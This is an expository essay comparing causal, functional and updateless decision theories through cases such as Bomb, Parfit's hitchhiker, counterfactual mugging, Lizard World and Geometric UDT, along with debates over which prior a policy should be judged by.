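Concern for others can do the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Schwarz's version, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences wants the lowest total. If the other stays silent, staying silent makes the total two years and confessing makes it ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. So staying silent is never worse, and CDT recommends it without treating the two choices as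 linked.

If Schwarz were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about other people. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

This is a plausible account of how many people come to keep promises and resist threats. But values are an imprecise substitute for a policy. A proud agent refuses even when the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, so that refusing has no advantage. An FDT agent would pay in that case. One of Schwarz's commenters also objects that his approach no longer distinguishes an agent's goals from its strategy for reaching them. If an agent only wants money, making it proud gives it a different goal and doesn't tell us what the original agent should have done.

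It is hard to think of an ordinary value that would lead someone to take Left in Bomb. Schmied tries to imagine one in a story about a person who weeps, reaches for the Right box and finally takes Left, because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. If that loyalty matters more to him than his life, even CDT recommends taking Left. Otherwise, he is carrying out a commitment that he can't break, and a causalist can regard him like someone who had taken a pill.

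### How the agent came to be there

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski argues that a decision problem must include how agents come to be in it, and he applies this to Bomb. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, so the problem also includes all the cases where it predicts correctly, and in those an agent that would take Left finds the box empty. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and says that the bet no longer looks rational. Another commenter compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

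Neither comparison quite fits, because the agent in Bomb can still take the other box, whereas the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off. The second commenter gives a better example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays you $2 if you win and costs you $1 if you lose. If you lose, you can still back out after the coin lands. If you win, the predictor pays you only if it predicts that you would have paid had you lost. If the predictor is always right, someone who would pay after losing gains $0.50 per bet on average, while someone who would back out gains nothing.

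After you have lost the bet, you know what each option will cost, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out. MacAskill could accept this and add that it is good to be the sort of person who pays. Most people would probably pay the dollar, but that may reflect their values, specifically a belief that backing out of a bet is wrong.

Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of game theory. A strategy is subgame-optimal if it is the best way to continue from every point in the game, including points the player should never expect to reach. Taking Right is the subgame-optimal choice once there is a bomb in Left. UDT drops this requirement and chooses the strategy with the best overall result.

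### Predictors as players

The proposal for pragmatic FDT also replies to MacAskill about Bomb. A predictor that responds to what an agent would do in some situation is in effect another player, and Bomb has the same structure as a ransomware attack. The attacker can encrypt a company's files, which corresponds to putting a bomb in Left. The company can pay to get them back, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and lose them. The comparison adds to MacAskill's story that the attacker also loses if the company refuses, through wasted effort and trouble with the police. The attacker therefore tries to predict which companies will pay and leaves the others alone.

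Suppose the ransom is $100,000, the files are worth $1 million to the company, and the attacker misjudges 5% of companies of either kind:

- Refuse: 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000
- Pay: 0.95 × $100,000 = $95,000

Refusing to pay is the cheaper policy if the error rate is below one in eleven. But a company that refuses and is attacked anyway loses $900,000 more than if it had paid. On this view, an FDT agent that takes Left in Bomb is in the same position as that company, which had very bad luck with a policy that prevents nearly all attacks.

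The comparison makes FDT's advice look more reasonable and shows that the advice doesn't depend on numbers in the trillions of trillions. But some of the comparison's appeal may come from features that MacAskill and Schwarz deliberately exclude. A real company expects more attacks, and other criminals will hear how it responded to this one. In Bomb, the predictor is dead and nobody is left to deter. To match Bomb, we would have to ask whether a company should still give up $1 million of files to save $100,000 when it is about to close and its refusal will stay secret.

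Treating the predictor as a player doesn't settle the argument either, because the same disagreement arises inside game theory. Game theorists often reject strategies that aren't subgame-optimal, on the grounds that a threat is empty if the player making it would have no reason to carry it out.

### Whether any premise would move the other side

MacAskill and Schwarz compare the acts open to an agent that is already looking at the bomb or the blackmailer's letter, while Demski and the proponents of FDT compare policies across everything that could have happened. Each side supports its verdict with a general principle that the other side has no reason to accept. Guaranteed Payoffs treats what the agent has seen as fixed, which proponents of FDT deny. Demski's standard of average results includes cases that the agent knows did not occur, which MacAskill and Schwarz think are irrelevant.

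Schwarz writes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. In reply to a comment, he suggests testing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He thinks CDT would usually do best on that test, but he admits that he can't prove it is the right test.

Both sides agree that an agent able to bind itself before looking should commit to taking Left, provided D is below $10²⁶. One of MacAskill's commenters infers that a person who sees the bomb and takes Right has merely failed to make a useful commitment. A writer generally sympathetic to UDT replies that no such commitment exists, and that it is rational for a selfish person without one to take Right. He says he doesn't know how to answer this argument without showing that selfish values of this kind are mistaken.

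A general premise about preferences would be more promising. Representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as consistency, must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can adapt James Joyce's theorem for CDT to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because the theorem assumes that if an agent supposes that it performs an act, it does perform the act in the supposed situation. But when an FDT agent supposes that its output is "refuse", the blackmailer probably makes no threat in that situation, so there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz wants to know which of CDT's conditions on preference FDT rejects. With an answer, the two sides could argue about those conditions instead of bomb cases, though they might well disagree about them too.

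### Bomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

Examples can still change the minds of people whose judgments about them are inconsistent. Many who find FDT's advice in Bomb absurd think the hitchhiker should pay the driver after the rescue. But several of MacAskill's commenters point out that paying also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since the hitchhiker is already safe. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must either reject the principle or say that the hitchhiker values gratitude and honesty more than $1,000.

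The two cases differ in how much it costs to follow the policy. They also differ in what the agent has gained from it. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver correctly foresaw the payment. The agent who takes Left in Bomb has gained nothing from the policy, because the predictor got it wrong. We can vary these two things separately:

| | The policy helped bring the agent here | The agent is here despite the policy |
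|---|---|---|
| Moderate cost | Pay the driver $1,000 | Accept a $1,000 fine to avoid paying $100 |
| Terrible cost | Cut off your own leg | Take the box with the bomb |

One commenter thinks people react badly to tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and a less accurate predictor. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right on seeing the fine costs $99. An agent that sees the fine and takes Left loses $900 more than it would by taking Right. This still looks like a mistake to a causalist, but people make this kind of mistake on principle, and "insane" seems too strong a word for it.

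In a case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if it expects that, 30 years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. Cutting it off is the better policy unless losing the leg would destroy at least about 99.9% of the value of being awake. This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, since you have already received the benefit, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy to cut off the leg. So people react differently to Bomb and to the hitchhiker at least partly because of how much you lose in each case.

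But paying isn't always attractive when the stakes are small. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a reader, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She has no way to make him pay. She convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had worked out that he should return the $9 under FDT, and that she would otherwise have given him $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, since $11 is more than $10. Most people would feel no inclination to do this. The hitchhiker got a thousand times what the driver asks for, from someone who saved their life, whereas Fred ends up only $1 better off and owes Alice nothing.

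Carrying out a policy when it has already benefited you, but abandoning it when the predictor has made a mistake, is itself a policy that can be predicted. An agent that follows this compromise would pay in the hitchhiker case and take Right in Bomb. But because it takes Right whenever it sees a bomb, the predictor will almost always put a bomb in Left. The compromise may be appealing because it costs only $100 in Bomb. In the ransomware example, a company that plans to refuse but pays once its files are encrypted has a policy of paying, and an attacker who can predict this will attack it 95% of the time.

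## Which beliefs a policy should be judged by

Refusing ransoms is the cheaper policy if attackers misjudge fewer than one company in eleven, and taking Left is the better policy in Bomb because the predictor almost never makes a mistake. Both examples come with the probabilities given, but a real agent has to come up with its own. It can't just use its current beliefs because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent will act as it would have committed itself to act only if it stops conditioning on what it has seen. It still needs some beliefs to judge policies by, so a theory that recommends the best policy must specify whose beliefs to use and from what time.

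### Counterfactual mugging

The usual test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. In LessWrong's version, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose you first hear about this after the coin has landed tails, you fully believe it, and you will never meet the predictor again.

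Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

Now that you know the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse, and a UDT agent pays.

Paying the mugger is harder to accept than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is alive because they are someone who pays, whereas the person who pays the mugger never gets anything for it. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* calls the hitchhiker's case "all-upside" and the mugger's "mixed-upside", because the benefit of paying the mugger goes to other possible selves. The difference disappears if the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays then gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who never pays gains nothing.

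*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game without a mugger. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. This second policy loses less on average, but it requires Alice to give up 25 cents when she has a low card and nothing to hide, even if she will play only once. People sometimes do this when they refuse to answer personal questions even though the true answer would be harmless.

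### When the prior matters

A policy judged by the prior can still respond to evidence. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an example of choosing between avocado and hummus sandwiches, and Demski answered it with a policy of eating whichever you turn out to like. That policy does best by the prior, and under it you eat hummus once you prefer it, however strongly the prior favoured avocado. What you eat after discovering that you like hummus affects only the cases in which you like hummus, so you would choose the same sandwich whether your prior gave those cases a probability of 30% or 3%.

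In counterfactual mugging, however, what you do on tails also affects what you get on heads, so you have to weigh one case against the other. If h is the prior probability of heads, paying is the better policy when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

This holds if h is above 1/101, or about 1%. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the two 0.5s in the advance calculation come from. With a fair coin, few people will dispute the number. But by the time you hear of the deal, your probability of heads is zero, so the 0.5 has to be a belief you held earlier, or one you would have held if you had thought about it.

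### A digit of pi

We can replace the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 if told it was even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks you for $100.

If you had never worked out the digit, you would have thought odd and even equally likely, and paying would again have looked $4,950 better in advance. But standard probability theory doesn't allow this calculation. As Bloom and Demski explain in *Logical Uncertainty*, it assumes "logical omniscience", or perfect knowledge of logic. A logically omniscient agent would always have been certain that the digit was even, so it would always have expected to lose $100 by paying. A theory can recommend paying only if its prior gives some probability to a mathematical claim that could not have been true.

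How much mathematics should the prior leave out? *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the intuition that a "stupid" agent, which can't work out the digit, should agree to pay. It seems equally natural that an agent to whom the digit is obvious should refuse. But a stupid agent can become a clever one, or build one. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi but has to write a program that can, and the program will then meet the mugger. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts, so it writes a program that pays, even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

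An agent that gradually grows cleverer and wants to stay consistent with its earlier plans has to keep paying in the same way, while an agent that was clever from the start would refuse. The two agents may now know the same things, and they act differently only because one of them used to be ignorant.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the case isn't well defined if you check the digit yourself. If the digit is in fact odd, your check would have shown that, so there is no answer to what you would do after finding that it was even. This is a good objection to that version of the case. If you instead rely on what the predictor tells you, it can find out how you would respond by telling a simulation of you that the digit is even, but then you have some reason to doubt what it tells you.

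A digit also differs from a coin in that the predictor can look it up before making the offer. If you would have thought it more than about 99% likely that the predictor had deliberately picked an even digit, refusing is the better policy. So the prior has to cover how the predictor chose the digit as well as the digit itself.

### Choosing an earlier point of view

The simplest candidate is whatever the agent believed when it first committed to following the best policy. The agent actually held those beliefs, and we know when. But an agent that commits on Tuesday will then pay the mugger if it first heard about the coin on Wednesday, and refuse if it heard on Monday. It will also keep following a policy based on any mistaken beliefs it held on Tuesday. Plenty of people have given up the religion or politics they grew up with, and wouldn't want to spend their lives following the plan that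 looked best when they were twelve. Commitment races make this problem worse, because they push agents to commit when they know least.

Another candidate is the beliefs of an idealised earlier self, who knew about the predictor and its rules but not how the coin had landed. Nobody ever had those beliefs, since you heard about the deal and the result at the same moment. We have to construct them by choosing which knowledge to remove, and the best policy depends on how much we remove. If we remove only the result of the coin toss, you should pay. If we go back to before the hitchhiker set out, the best policy might be to refuse all lifts, if that would have kept them out of the desert. Fisher's critical point, just before the first event in the story, settles how much to remove only when the story has a beginning.

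It is doubtful that such a point of view is well defined. When the uncertain fact is a digit of pi, the idealised self has to forget that the digit is 8 while remembering enough arithmetic to plan, and that arithmetic implies that the digit is 8. It also isn't clear what a self that hasn't yet been born into any particular world should believe about anything, including whether it might be born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5. Even with a complete description of this self, it might be impossible to work out which policy it would choose.

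UDT usually judges a policy by a prior from before all observation. The advantage of this prior is that it doesn't depend on when the agent committed. According to *Embedded Agency*, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, as an ideal Bayesian agent can because its prior already contains all the possibilities. Someone also has to supply this prior, which Demski concedes is a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. He thinks the drawback is small for an agent that already has a prior, as in many Bayesian models. People don't have one, or at least not one they can write down.

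### Lizard World

A prior from before any observation also has to be very broad, or the agent could never learn what kind of world it is in. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that this breadth can prevent a UDT agent from using what it learns. Suppose the agent's prior gives some probability to being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy everywhere else is to act on updated beliefs. The agent is born on Earth instead, where it meets the mugger. A policy of paying him would forfeit the lizards' reward, so the agent may refuse, even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World.

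Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World, and suppose the agent would certainly meet the mugger on Earth. If the lizards pay $10,000, the two policies are worth:

- Pay the mugger: (1 − q) × $4,950
- Refuse: q × $10,000

Refusing is better if q is above about 33%. If the lizards pay $10 million, a q of 0.05% is enough to make refusing better. UDT is supposed to recommend paying the mugger, but it does so only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the benefit of paying.

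A commenter replies that ordinary Bayesian agents can have silly priors too. One might believe that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski answers that an ordinary agent can at least lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. A UDT agent keeps using its original probability, so a lifetime without lizards makes no difference. This is a fair reply for most strange hypotheses, but it doesn't help much with the commenter's god, who leaves no evidence until the agent has died.

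Demski also imagines a mugger who returns every week, forever, always citing the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid on tails. The stakes are the same each week, so a UDT agent that pays once pays every time. Demski expects many readers to feel like fools by the hundredth week, when they have handed over $10,000. Some of his commenters would happily keep paying, and one points out that this is no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment.

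### Letting the prior improve

Demski traces the problem to our usual assumption that the prior in a decision problem is correct. Formal results often depend on a similar assumption. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for instance, proves that a theory it calls PDT gives the highest average utility of any decision theory, but only if the models agents use to choose their acts are correct and the theory itself has no direct effect on utility. Outside problems where the prior is assumed to be correct, agents are still finding out which prior they ought to have. Demski concludes that they should update on what they learn about this, while remaining updateless about things like coin tosses.

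Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, developed an earlier version of this idea for agents who haven't thought of every possibility. Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a low probability. When a closed-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it keeps to its old plan. An open-minded agent instead works out what prior it should have had at the beginning, then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

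Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice and another driver are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The other driver moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. A normal driver will swerve if she is going to drive on regardless, but a crazy one never swerves. If Alice sees the other driver drive on, her two policies have these payoffs:

| Alice's policy on seeing the other driver drive on | Normal driver | Crazy driver |
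|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

The policy of driving on earns 0 against a normal driver, because he foresees it and swerves. It is the better policy if the prior probability of a crazy driver is below 10%. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to drive on. Then the other driver also drives on, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If she decides on 50%, driving on is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

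The objection is that a normal driver can take advantage of this. He foresees that driving on will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he drives on, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also always avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy. This seems right in their example, since the alternative is to crash into every crazy driver, but it gives up some of the protection from exploitation that makes updatelessness attractive.

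They deliberately leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior. Under one popular rule, becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Critics reply that the discovery may be evidence about the old ones. A commenter on Demski's essay worries more generally that an agent can't tell in advance which changes to its prior are safe, since somebody might punish exactly the change it makes. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the theory still behaves fairly sensibly when it does.

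### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) proposes a specific procedure. Its example is an AI that doesn't yet know whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each a 50% chance and will soon be able to find out. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the real world counts, UDT readily chooses to make whatever humans turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

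Now suppose that human values also extend to worlds that aren't real, so that people who love puppies care equally about what the AI would have made if humans had loved rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". The policies are then worth:

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
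| Make whatever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT always makes rainbows, even after it has found out that humans value puppies. Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they don't reach agreement, the AI acts on its updated beliefs, as in the bottom row. Otherwise it chooses the policy f that maximises the product of their gains:

Π [EU_h(f) − EU_h(b)]

Here h runs over the hypotheses, EU_h is expected utility according to h, and b is the policy the AI follows if there is no agreement. In this example no trade between the hypotheses is possible, because every extra rainbow in either world means fewer puppies. The AI therefore makes whatever humans value. It acts like a UDT agent whose prior gave rainbows about 47% instead of 50%, which makes it indifferent between the three policies. Demski calls this adjusted prior "fair" and the AI's original prior "honest".

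One commenter thinks the AI should always make rainbows, because if people care equally about both worlds, whichever hypothesis is true, it may as well make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski replies that Geometric UDT does better by people's true values, whatever they are. The table doesn't support this, since if humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain is worth 100. Geometric UDT does protect against getting nothing. That protection may well be worth having, but it gives no reason to choose Geometric UDT to an agent that maximises expected utility by its honest prior.

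Demski admits a further problem, which arises when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any policy that is better under one is then worse under the other, so the product is zero for every policy that is worse under neither, even if that policy is an improvement under other hypotheses. If the AI considers so many hypotheses that each has an opposite, any policy that improves on acting on its updated beliefs under one hypothesis is worse under another.

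Bargaining also changes the answer to counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are the negotiating parties, tails loses $100 and heads has nothing to offer in return, so the agent refuses. In his 2024 essay, Demski gives a rough calculation in which it pays sometimes. The mugger comes five times about the same toss, the agent has $500, and both parties end up with nothing if they can't agree:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
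|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. But if the party representing tails could reject the bargain and keep its $500, it would never agree to pay. If the parties are instead hypotheses about what humans value, and the agent uses its prior for the coin rather than bargaining over it, the agent may pay every time. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties the agent should bargain over.

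### Dai's open problems

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that he is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track. He thinks its main achievement may have been to reveal problems that few people had noticed. Besides the question of how to define what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, he lists these:

- Commitment races can arise over who reasons first as well as who acts first, and the obvious remedy, being updateless about logic too, is hard to make work.
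- UDT treats different approaches to problems like Sleeping Beauty as different preferences, not different beliefs. Dai isn't sure that this is right or where such preferences would come from.
- In a population made up mostly of UDT agents, who cooperate with strangers in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma because most strangers are like them, a few undetected CDT agents do better than everyone else by defecting.
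- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and reason about how its decisions are linked to other people's. Humans can't do this, so it is unclear how they should reason about such links.

The remaining problem on his list is indexical values, which refer to the agent's own position, such as wanting money for myself rather than for someone just like me. An agent with such values cares about both outcomes before the toss, but afterwards it may care only about the self who saw tails. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't have indexical values, though people seem to. A person with such values can agree that the coin was fair and that 50% is the right prior, and still refuse to pay $100 for the benefit of a self who saw heads.
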